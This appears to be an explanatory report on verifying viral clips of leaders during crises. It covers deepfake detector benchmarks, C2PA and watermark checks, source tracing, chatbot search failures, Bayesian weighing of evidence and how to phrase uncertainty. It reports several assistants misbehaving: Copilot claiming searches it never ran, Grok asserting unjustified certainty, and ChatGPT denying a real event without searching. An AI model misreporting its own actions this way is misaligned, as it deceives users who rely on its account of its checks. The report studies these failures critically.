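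Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce what happens to a video as it spreads. They took 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fakes from recent generators and editing tools, and put each through one to 20 rounds of the compression that platforms such as X, TikTok and WhatsApp apply. They ran 18 detectors with publicly available code on them. When they set the thresholds so that each detector would wrongly flag only 1% of real clips, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

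The detector WaveRep looks for faint high-frequency patterns that generators leave in a picture. Its AUC was 0.93 before compression but fell to nearly 0.5 within five rounds, because the platforms' software had removed the patterns. Another detector, D3, looks at how the picture changes from frame to frame. Compression barely affected its performance, but at its normal setting it flagged 44% of the real videos as fake.

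A copy of the border clip that has gone from X to WhatsApp and back may have lost the traces a detector needs, so it is worth finding the earliest upload before running one. If a detector finds no manipulation in a much-forwarded copy, that is very weak evidence that the clip is real.

Detectors have even more trouble with crisis footage. Some of them use a vision-language model, the kind of AI that lets an assistant describe a picture. Two of the strongest of these caught a smaller share of fakes, by about 13 percentage points, when the clips showed war, crime, disasters or security-camera footage. Liu and colleagues think this is because real footage of such events is also blurry and chaotic. D3's false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points on real videos with camera effects like those of a phone. One detector could therefore miss a fake set in a burning street, and another could flag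 a shaky phone recording of a real speech as fake.

Formal speeches are more orderly scenes, and *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on them. It used 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians giving speeches, holding briefings and so on, and 2,632 real clips from sources such as the White House and the Kremlin. Published detectors trained on general video had AUCs between 0.448 and 0.781. They were supposed to flag 5% of real footage but flagged between 10.6% and 15.1%. The researchers' own detector reached an AUC of 0.941, so better tools are possible, though an assistant or a member of the public would need access to one.

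*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on 173 videos, a mix of political deepfakes that had circulated and authentic recordings, some of which people had wrongly called deepfakes. In September 2025, the most accurate of three commercial detectors classified 77.3% of the videos correctly. Among the AI models asked directly, GPT-5 judged 68.8% correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 74.0% right. One free model scored 81.5% by calling every video fake, because most of them were.

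The paid models did better on AUC, with GPT-5 at 85.3%, Claude at 80.0% and Gemini at 79.7%. Their scores therefore carried some information about which videos were fake, even though their yes-or-no answers were worse than always saying "fake". But these figures may overstate how well the models would do soon after a video appears. Outside checkers had already verified every video in the collection, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the paid models may have benefited from looking things up online. If a model found an existing fact-check, its answer doesn't show that it can detect a fake from the video itself.

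Neither test set includes an important kind of leader fake, authentic footage with a cloned voice laid over it, as in the fake admission by Pakistan's army spokesman. Liu and colleagues tested pictures without sound, and the fakes in *CivicBench* came entirely from text-to-video generators.

### Credentials and watermarks

Provenance data consists of signed records or hidden watermarks that identify the device or program that made a file, so using it doesn't require guessing from how a clip looks. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains the main methods.

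The leading standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. A camera or editing program attaches a record of where the file came from and what has happened to it since, then signs the record cryptographically. If anyone changes the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Anyone with a checking tool can see who signed the file and whether it is still intact.

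A hidden watermark consists of tiny changes that the generator makes to the picture or sound as it produces them, which people can't notice but a matching detector can find. Google's version is SynthID. A watermark holds less information than a signed record, but OpenAI notes that it can survive changes that remove the record, such as taking a screenshot.

Two companies offer tools that people can use themselves. One is Google, whose spokesman said that the Gemini app could recognise images made by Google's own AI through SynthID, an invisible watermark. In the NewsGuard test, Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's image generator, and Gemini identified all five. Gemini could not use SynthID to check Sora videos, and the spokesman said that Google had so far announced verification only for its own content.

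In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its images would carry C2PA records and SynthID watermarks, and previewed a public page for checking them. The measures cover only OpenAI's own products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. OpenAI's help pages list images, audio files and PDFs as accepted formats, but not video, so somebody with the border clip could submit only a still or the soundtrack. It is unclear how well a watermark in the original video would survive the extraction.

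A positive result from these tools is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a checker finds SynthID in the border clip, that is strong evidence that an AI system made or altered it, because a camera doesn't add that watermark. If the checker finds nothing, the clip could have come from a camera, from a generator that this checker doesn't cover, or from one that adds no mark. Cakiroglu and colleagues built their fakes with eight openly available generators because those add no mark and so would suit an attacker. The EU now requires generated videos to carry a mark, but someone trying to start a war is unlikely to choose a tool that complies.

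Lin and colleagues worry that labelling schemes could lead people to trust anything without a label. An assistant could easily encourage the same mistake if it reported "no AI watermark detected" without saying how many fakes would pass the check.

Even a positive result may show only that an AI tool processed the file. OpenAI says a detected signal means that its tools generated or exported the content, and an authentic photograph that somebody brightened in ChatGPT might fit that description. Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which manipulate the signals to make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. For example, someone could run a real, embarrassing speech by country A's president through an AI editor that changes almost nothing, then spread the marked copy. People would find the watermark and dismiss the speech. Young and colleagues want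 checking sites to show what was edited, which would help here.

A valid C2PA signature is potentially the best evidence that a clip is genuine. If the border clip had a valid signature from the president's office, the office almost certainly issued it, though that wouldn't show that what he said is true. The strength of the signature also depends on the device. Young and colleagues argue that an ordinary offline camera can't give a high-confidence record unless it has secure hardware. They modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and digital fingerprints that match files. According to The Decoder, only 20 gave high-confidence results. The Microsoft report recommends showing the public only those, which seems sensible when people are frightened and in a hurry.

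Most clips of leaders will probably reach an assistant without usable provenance data, because the copies people forward are often screen recordings or re-uploads. Checking for this data is still worth doing and takes a minute or two.

### Tracing the source

An old clip with a new caption is the easiest falsehood to expose. If somebody posted the same footage three years ago, it can't show an announcement made tonight, however authentic it is. The Express Tribune used this method on the Putin video from October 2023.

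The standard method is to take several frames from the video and run a reverse image search on each. A search engine such as Google's turns a frame's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches among the images it has indexed. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a free browser extension, with more than 140,000 users, that combines this search with related checks. The extension can extract key frames from a video and read its metadata. It also compares text and images with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have exposed, and warns about social media accounts that have appeared on lists of unreliable sources.

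When chatbots appear to search for a picture, they often search for a written description of it, which is much less reliable than a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test did this. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a photograph of a kitchen in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake for one of a kitchen in Ukraine after shelling, because the same words fitted both. A search for "president in dark suit at lectern with flag" would bring back hundreds of speeches. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a true reverse image search, but not consistently.

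Some chatbots also reported searches that they hadn't run. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have used Google Lens, TinEye and a tool from the investigative group Bellingcat on a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, and concluded that the picture showed a cathedral in Moscow. An assistant should therefore link to any older copy it finds, so that the user can look at it and check that the search was real.

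Finding no older copy of a clip is weak evidence about whether it is real. GPT-5 classified a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, even though the press had published it. Part of its reasoning was that such a striking picture would have appeared in the press, and it could find no copy at a news agency. This reasoning would be even worse for the border clip, because a genuine video that is 20 minutes old also has no older copies. A failed search makes it somewhat less likely that the clip is recycled, but is little help in judging whether it is a deepfake.

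The next step is to look at who posted the video first. The account in the example has 4,000 followers. If its earlier posts are football jokes, its owner would have to explain how they got a recording of the president before everybody else. There may be a good explanation, such as a cousin at the state broadcaster. If the owner says they copied the clip from a Telegram channel, the assistant should look for it there. The earlier copy may also be longer, which can show that the alarming sentence was part of a joke or a quotation, or that the president was describing a military exercise.

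The assistant can also check the leader's own channels. If the same video appears on the president's verified account and the presidency's website, that largely settles whether it is real. The assistant does have to confirm that the account belongs to the president. A paid blue tick doesn't prove this, but a link to the account from the government's website is better evidence. It also helps if the account is years old and has posted announcements that newspapers later reported.

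An official account can still carry a false message if someone has hacked it. There don't seem to be good figures on how often this happens to heads of state during a crisis, but hackers did put the false Ukrainian surrender on a real television channel's ticker. The obvious defence is to look for the same announcement on a second official channel run by different people. Someone who has stolen the password to the president's X account probably doesn't also control the defence ministry's website and the evening news. If only one account carries the announcement and the others are posting about unrelated matters, caution is reasonable. An abrupt change of language or style and a post that disappears after a few minutes are also warning signs.

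In a coup, even tracing a video to its source can fail. Soldiers may hold both the broadcaster and the ministries, and a technically authentic recording could show the president speaking under armed threat. Tracing would correctly establish that the state had issued the video, but not who was running the state.

### News reports and official silence

A clip can fit the news and still be fake. Grok treated the news as confirmation of the fake airport clip, and ChatGPT and Gemini made the same mistake when NewsGuard showed them a Sora video of an American immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. Both said that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it.

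In Full Fact's trial, assistants also mistook fake images of real events for photographs. In March 2026 somebody set fire to a Jewish charity's ambulances in Golders Green, London, and Grok took an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances for a photograph of the attack. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

Suppose Reuters confirms an explosion on the border ten minutes after the clip appears. The report makes it more likely that country A has attacked, and a little more likely that its president has said so, but it doesn't show whether this recording came from the president. An assistant that finds the report should still tell the user about it, whatever the assistant concludes about the video.

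A report can authenticate a clip only if it concerns the same recording or the same speech. The best evidence is a broadcaster's own footage, shot from another angle, of the president saying the same sentence, because a faker would have had to make two matching videos and get the broadcaster to air one. An account from a reporter who was in the room is nearly as good. An article that only describes "a video circulating online" adds no evidence, and ten such articles may all go back to the same post.

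How much an assistant can infer from official silence depends on what the clip supposedly shows. A televised address to the nation should appear elsewhere almost immediately, because such addresses are meant to reach the public. If only one small account has it, that is suspicious even after 20 minutes. But if the clip is supposedly a secret recording of the president talking to his generals, official channels wouldn't carry it whether or not it was real, so their silence is almost no evidence either way.

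An unprepared government may need about an hour to respond, so the lack of a denial after 20 minutes is not an admission that the video is real. Silence that lasted until the next morning would be harder to explain. Some governments also have reasons not to deny a false clip. It may frighten an enemy, or a response might reveal where the president is.

### Searching for the answer

Most of the useful checks above require a search, and an assistant can fail at the search step before it looks at any evidence. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation.

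ChatGPT's first answer was more likely wrong because it hadn't searched the web than because that version's training ended in September 2024. Wired blamed the models' training, but CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, and its training had presumably not changed in between. Searching costs money and makes answers slower, so assistants use automatic rules to decide when to do it. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer resources.

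That last detail is worrying because an automatic filter may also classify a question about a president announcing a war as nonsense. The stranger the real event, the more likely the assistant is to answer from memory, which won't include a surprise attack that has just happened. An assistant that hasn't searched, or can't, therefore has no basis for denying that something happened tonight.

When assistants do search, they can answer questions about fresh news very accurately. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions in total, each based on same-day BBC reporting in one of six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a one-day comparison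 without answer options, the chatbots' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points on average. Turning off web search lowered their accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 points.

Suzgun and colleagues then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 71.5% of them, the chatbot had found either nothing relevant (38.8%) or a source on the same topic that gave different details (32.7%). The chatbots generally understood the right article when they found it, and misreading a correct source caused only 3.3% of the errors.

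This is encouraging for the hours after a fact-check appears, but worrying for the hour before. Every question in the study had a published answer on one of the best-indexed news sites in the world. For the border clip, there may be no right article to find, and a search engine will return the closest match it has, perhaps a report on last month's border talks or an analysis of whether the president would ever order a strike. A chatbot could read those pages faithfully and still give a confident, wrong answer.

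Accuracy was also lower for Hindi, at 79.3%, than for the other five languages, where it ranged from 88.9% to 91.3%. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Asked about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant crews, they gave 10–12%, from English sources, but the figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. Still, if the only early report on the border clip comes from a local radio station in a language that search engines index poorly, the assistant may miss it. Searching in the language of the speech as well as the language of the question would help.

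The way people word their questions can also mislead an assistant. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues slipped a false detail into English-language questions, such as crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false details but chose the right answer only 46% of the time. Each chatbot was tested on only 100 such questions. The researchers also designed them to mislead, so ordinary users' mistakes might do less damage.

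People who have just seen a frightening clip seldom ask about it neutrally. Someone who asks "Why is our president attacking them?" is assuming that the video is authentic, the translation is right and an attack is under way. An assistant that searches for reasons for the attack will find some, because commentators have been writing about the two countries for years. It should first check whether there has been an attack, and separately search for where the clip came from.

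### What each check shows

The times below are rough guesses for someone who already has the clip and a link to the post. An assistant with the right tools could be faster. Combining several results into one level of confidence is a separate problem.

| Check | Minutes | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an existing fact-check or known fake | 1–2 | Nearly settles the matter if it concerns the same clip | Very little in the first hour |
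| Reverse image search on several frames | 3–10 | An older copy proves that the footage isn't new | The clip is a little less likely to be recycled, but could be a deepfake |
| Leader's official channels | 2–5 | Strong evidence that the office issued it, especially if two separate channels carry it | Suspicious for a public address; almost nothing for a supposed leak |
| First account to post it | 5–15 | May lead to a longer copy or an admission that it is satire | The origin remains unknown, which is a reason for caution |
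| C2PA record | 1–2 | Shows who signed the file and whether it has changed since | Very little, because many copies lose the record |
| Google's or OpenAI's watermark checker | 1–3 | Strong evidence that AI made or altered the file | Very little, because many generators add no mark that the tool can read |
| News reports | 3–10 | Independent footage of the same speech is strong evidence; a report of the strike confirms only the strike | Little at first, more as hours pass |
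| Deepfake detector on the earliest copy | 5–10 | Some evidence of AI, but false alarms are common | Weak evidence that the clip is authentic, and weaker still after reposting |
| Looking for visual mistakes | 2–5 | Weak evidence of AI, since cameras and compression cause similar flaws | Weak evidence that the clip is authentic, since good fakes have few flaws |

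## How confident can the answer be, and how should it say so?

Twenty minutes after the border clip appears, no single check is likely to settle whether it is real. An assistant will probably have a few weak clues and will need to judge how much they prove together. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, is a way to combine them. Most of the numbers it needs for a leader clip are guesses, so it can't give a precise answer, but it does show which clues matter and how easily a few weak ones can produce false certainty.

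### Bayes' rule and the border clip

The rule is simplest with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that a clip is fake mean a 75% chance, because three out of four such clips would be fake. To take account of a new clue, multiply the odds by the clue's likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the clue if the clip is fake, divided by the probability of seeing it if the clip is real:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the clue if fake ÷ probability of the clue if real)

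All the inputs in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for leader clips. "Real" means the president gave this speech tonight, and "fake" means somebody made the clip with AI. The assistant starts at even odds, 1 to 1.

The first clue is that no official channel carries the speech after 20 minutes. If the clip is fake, the probability of this silence is 0.95, which leaves a small chance that a hacked channel is carrying the speech. If the clip is real, the probability is 0.30, because the president's office would probably have posted the speech by now but might be slow. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, so the odds that the clip is fake are now 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance.

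Next, the assistant runs a detector that flags 80% of fakes and 20% of authentic clips. It flags this clip, which multiplies the odds of a fake by four and raises the chance from 76% to 93%. But detectors give more false alarms on some compressed footage. If this one flags 50% of authentic clips once a platform has compressed them, the same result raises the chance only to 84%. Even that may be too high, because it assumes that the detector still catches 80% of compressed fakes. If it flagged real and fake clips equally often, the chance would stay at 76%.

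| Evidence | Probability if fake (illustrative) | Probability if real (illustrative) | Odds of a fake | Chance of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 minutes of silence | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 20 minutes of silence, then a flag from the detector | 0.80 | 0.20 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| The same, but with a compressed clip | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| Three hours of silence, no detector | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

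The last row shows how much waiting can help. A real address to the nation would almost certainly reach an official channel within three hours, so if none has carried it by then, the video is 95% likely to be fake, even without a detector's result.

A clue suggests that a clip is fake only if it is more likely with a fake than with a real clip, and it's easy to forget to make that comparison. If the border clip were presented as a secret recording, for example, the probability of official silence would be about 0.95 whether the clip was real or fake. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so after three hours of silence the chance of a fake would still be 50%.

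A clean result from a detector should lower the estimated chance that the video is fake. The detector in the example misses 20% of fakes and passes 80% of authentic clips, so a clean result divides the odds of a fake by four. After 20 minutes of silence, that would lower the chance from 76% to 44%.

The example also leaves out the possibility that the clip is authentic footage from another occasion. Suppose the starting chances are 50% for a real announcement, 35% for a deepfake and 15% for old footage. Silence is just as likely with old footage as with a deepfake, but the detector is only as likely to flag old footage as any other authentic video. After 20 minutes of silence and a flag from the detector, the chances are 82% for a deepfake, 9% for old footage and 9% for a real announcement. The assistant could then be only 82% sure that the video is a deepfake but 91% sure that the president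 didn't make this announcement tonight, which is more useful to the person at the border.

### Where the starting odds come from

The example started at even odds for convenience, but the result depends heavily on that choice. If the assistant had started with a 20% chance that the clip was fake, 20 minutes of silence would have raised it to 44%, leaving the clip more likely real than fake. If it had started at 90%, the same silence would have raised the chance to 97%.

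Ideally, the starting odds would come from a base rate, the share of similar clips that turn out to be fake. Grok's verdicts in Wack and Warren's sample split roughly evenly between true and false, but that is weak support for even odds on a leader's clip, because the verdicts are Grok's own and few of the requests concerned recordings.

Base rates also depend heavily on who chooses what to check. Professional fact-checkers rarely rate a claim true, but Wack and Warren found that Wisconsin Watch, a newsroom that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked true. An assistant that took its starting odds from a typical fact-check database would suspect almost every claim.

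Nobody seems to have published the base rate at which questioned clips of leaders turn out to be authentic. To calculate it, researchers would have to collect every leader clip that people questioned in its first hour, across several crises, and later find out which were authentic. They would have to include the genuine clips that everybody then forgot.

A narrower group of clips would give a more relevant base rate. Declarations of war posted by accounts with 4,000 followers, for example, are surely fake more often than videos of leaders in general. But once the assistant has used a clue to define the group, it can't count that clue again as separate evidence. If the base rate comes from clips that no official channel carried, it already accounts for the official silence.

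Without a good base rate, the assistant can try several starting probabilities that the clip is fake and check whether they lead to the same conclusion. After 20 minutes of silence, starting probabilities of 20% and 90% rise to 44% and 97%, so an honest answer has to be vague. After three hours, they rise to 83% and 99%, so people who started far apart would agree that the clip is probably fake.

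Tal Hagin, the analyst who wanted far stronger proof that an official video was fake than he would for a random TikTok, told Chowdhury that he holds claims to "a proportional standard of evidence". Bayes' rule explains why that makes sense. Suppose that one in 100 videos on a leader's official account is a deepfake, again an illustrative figure. If the detector from the example flags one of them, the chance it is fake rises from 1% to only about 4%. Raising it to 93% would take evidence 99 times as strong as it would for a clip that was equally likely to be real or fake at the outset.

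Under Hagin's standard, a still coffee cup is only weak evidence that a video from a prime minister's own account is fake. Official accounts can still be wrong, and the odds that a video is real start lower during a coup, after reports of a hack, or when the government is known to post AI-made videos. Grok could not have justified being "100% sure", because no amount of imperfect evidence can bring the probability to exactly 100%.

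### Counting the same clue twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each clue adds something new. Three hours of silence includes the first 20 minutes, so treating the two as separate clues counts those 20 minutes twice and gives a 98% chance of a fake instead of 95%.

Treating detectors as independent evidence can cause a larger error. Suppose three of them flag the clip, each with a likelihood ratio of four. Multiplying those ratios together and including the 20 minutes of silence gives a 99.5% chance that the clip is fake. But detectors trained on similar footage may make the same mistakes, and compression that causes an error in one may cause it in all of them. Suppose that, among clips the first detector has flagged, the second flags 95% of the fakes and 90% of the authentic ones. Its likelihood ratio is then barely above 1. If the third detector adds as little, the chance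 of a fake stays at about 93%, which is what the first detector and the silence give on their own.

The same thing can happen with people. Chowdhury describes a feedback loop around Netanyahu's videos, in which viewers misread visual glitches, Grok and Community Notes repeated their suspicions, and viewers then cited both as proof. Someone arriving late would have seen many users, Grok and Community Notes all apparently agreeing. If that person treated the three as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of three, they would go from even odds to a 96% chance that an authentic video was fake. The agreement largely came from the same few glitches, which are common in real videos and so are weak evidence of fakery.

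Hagin also noticed that when somebody debunked the sixth finger, people moved on to the next supposed flaw without rethinking the rest. If a clue turns out to be wrong, the assistant has to re-estimate the odds without it. The next flaw deserves less weight if someone found it by searching the video frame by frame, since a long enough search will turn up something odd in almost any compressed video.

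Before adding a clue, an assistant can check whether that clue could be wrong for the same reason as one it already has. If one press officer runs both the president's account and the presidency's website, silence from both may be a single clue. Silence from the president's office and from a foreign broadcaster with a reporter in the room is much closer to two separate clues.

### Words for probabilities

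Even a sound estimate is of little use if the reader misunderstands it. Intelligence agencies have this problem when they brief politicians. NIU, the American intelligence agencies' university, lists the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons among reports that used confidence language without explaining it. After that failure and the September 11 attacks, Congress required checks on how analysts express uncertainty.

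American analysts must now follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, which ties seven phrases to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. Defence Intelligence, part of the British defence ministry, has used the yardstick's phrases in its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

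| ICD 203 phrase | Range | UK phrase | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
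| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

On the American scale, the border clip would be "likely" fake at 76% and "very likely" fake at 84% or 93%. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no exact phrase for 93% or for even odds.

The British guidance prefers words because numbers can make a judgment look more precise than it is. That worry is reasonable for the border clip, since "76%" sounds like a measurement but came from guesses. But readers often don't know what probabilities the words stand for. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. People's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average when the sentences contained only words, and by 66% when the official range followed the phrase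 in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less, and fewer than half of the people given one clicked on it.

A phrase with a rough range, such as "probably fake (roughly 55–80%)", therefore seems better than a phrase or an exact figure alone. Wintle and colleagues also found that people disagreed more about negative phrases such as "unlikely" than about positive ones such as "likely". So "probably fake" is safer than "unlikely to be real", even though both can describe the same estimate.

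"Possible" is worse than either. In a CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, people broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people have taken "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. They also read the same phrase as more likely when the consequences are severe, and as less likely when the event is rare. A declaration of war is both rare and severe in its consequences, so it's hard to predict how someone would interpret "it's possible that the president said this".

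AI models mostly interpret words for probability as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested how 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, turn 11 phrases into numbers. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and gave similar values for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

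A model can know what "very likely" means and still say it at the wrong times. It also needs to be calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated assistant makes with 70% confidence are true. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 questions in subjects such as science and medicine, and scored the models' hedges by what people take the words to mean. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, those scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores did worse than chance. Those models are old and the questions had known answers, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable a current assistant's "probably" would be for a new clip of a leader.

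The agencies also separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that the clip is fake, and confidence is how solid the basis for that estimate is. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low, according to the information available, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The border estimate would presumably rate low, since it depends on 20 minutes of silence and a guess about the starting odds. An estimate of 76% based on hundreds of similar clips could rate much higher.

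An ODNI directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. "We have low confidence that the clip is probably fake" is hard to understand. The directive also asks analysts to explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, what would change their judgment. An assistant could likewise say that the clip is probably fake, then add that this estimate relies mostly on official silence and would reverse if the state broadcaster aired the speech.

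### How readers take an uncertain answer

Expressing uncertainty about a false claim can make people more likely to believe it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a March 2023 experiment in which Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. When the fact-check of a false headline expressed uncertainty, belief in the headline was 9.12 percentage points higher than among people who saw no fact-check.

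This result is worrying, but ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about only two of the 20 false headlines, so the result could depend heavily on those two stories. It was also unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and correctly confirmed only three. It had no live search. It often began its unsure answers with "It is possible that" before adding that it had no information, and some readers may have taken that opening as mild support.

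A later paper, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), found something different. In two experiments, a total of 705 Americans asked chatbots about political headlines. The chatbots used GPT-5.1, searched the web and began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". After an "Unverifiable" answer, trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.66 in the second. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 in the first experiment, about two-thirds as much as when the chatbot wrongly called them false, but rose by 0.19 in the second. Not all of these changes were statistically significant.

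The difference may come partly from the wording and the web search. If a chatbot has searched the web and still says "Unverifiable", readers may reasonably suspect that the story is false. They have less reason to suspect this when an older model says it doesn't know. This explanation is only a guess, because neither experiment compared different ways of expressing uncertainty. The studies also measured different things, belief in one and trust in the other.

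Both studies used headlines, and no participant had to decide whether to leave home. Still, the first experiment by He and colleagues suggests a serious risk for the border resident. If the president really has announced a strike, the resident could take "unverified" to mean something close to "false" and stay home.

Hedging can also make it harder to tell which way an answer leans. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers in a hedged, neutral or very confident tone. In 19.3% of cases, people's beliefs moved away from the AI's position. The figure fell to 12.2% when measured against the position people thought the AI had taken, so some people had misread the answer. People were more likely to move away from the AI's position when it hedged. Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most.

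An assistant should still hedge. In Wu and colleagues' factual questions, the AI was always right, so moving towards its answer was always an improvement, but an assistant judging a new clip of a leader will sometimes be wrong. Wu and colleagues also describe earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. In another study they cite, "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check for themselves. It seems best to say plainly whether the video is more likely real or fake, and to state the uncertainty straight afterwards. "Probably fake, though I can't rule out that it's real" is harder to misread than a paragraph of "might" and "could".

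Showing uncertainty in more elaborate ways can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking it in an AI's answers. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking the relations described in the answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the markings made the answer seem already checked. Citations can also give false reassurance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which they increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. An assistant that cites three articles about border tensions may therefore seem to have verified the president's speech.

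### "I cannot tell", "nobody can tell yet" and "probably fake"

These answers can sound alike to a worried reader, but they mean different things. "I cannot tell" refers to the assistant's own limits, such as being unable to open the link, having only screenshots, or lacking live search. Somebody else may already have the answer, so the user should look elsewhere immediately. ChatGPT should have said it couldn't tell whether Maduro had been captured, instead of denying it.

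"Nobody can tell yet" is much harder to justify than "I can't tell", because it's a claim about everyone else. The president knows whether he gave the speech, and so does anyone who was in the room. Even after a thorough search, the assistant can only say that it found no published confirmation or denial, and where and when it looked. If it looked in the right places, waiting makes sense, because new evidence will probably appear.

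"Probably fake" is an estimate that requires evidence. Failing to confirm the clip isn't enough, since an authentic clip could be just as hard to confirm after 20 minutes. In the border example, the estimate is based on the expectation that a real address to the nation would have appeared on official channels. Without a reason like that, the assistant should say it can't tell.

The opposite mistake is to say "I cannot tell" when the evidence points clearly one way, as Grok arguably did with the April Fool's rumour about Esmail Qaani. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. If the evidence supports 93% confidence, "I cannot tell" withholds something the user would want to know. Whether 93% is enough for a verdict also depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

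"Unverified" can mean that the assistant hasn't checked, that it checked and found nothing, or that it suspects a fake and prefers not to say so. Someone deciding whether to leave home would act differently in each case, so the assistant should say which one it means.

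## Can a wrong answer make the crisis worse?

No AI assistant's answer about a video is known to have changed a military decision. Governments keep many wartime decisions secret, so the lack of known cases is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened. The effects of other fakes and rumours, most of which spread without an assistant's help, are the best guide to how a wrong verdict could worsen a crisis.

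### Who might act on a wrong verdict

If an assistant wrongly says the border clip is real, the person who asked may flee. One family leaving needlessly does little harm, but if thousands leave at once, they could block the roads that ambulances need, and the army across the border might wonder why the town is emptying. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many people have fled because of a deepfake of a leader.

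Calling a real warning fake could be deadlier, because someone might stay home during an attack. In June 2025, Israel warned people in Tehran to evacuate before air strikes. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that Iranians distrusted these warnings by default. Many had heard decades of lies from their own government and didn't trust Israel either. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages added to the confusion. The article doesn't estimate how many people ignored a real warning. Some warnings also came at night during an internet blackout, when nobody could have asked an online assistant.

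False rumours can also set off mob violence, as they did in England in 2024 after the Southport stabbings. A fake clip of a leader blaming a minority for a bombing could presumably do the same, especially if an assistant confirmed it. But no published case seems to link a leader deepfake to a mob attack. An assistant may be more dangerous to an individual when it names a culprit, as Grok did when it misidentified the man who shot Charlie Kirk.

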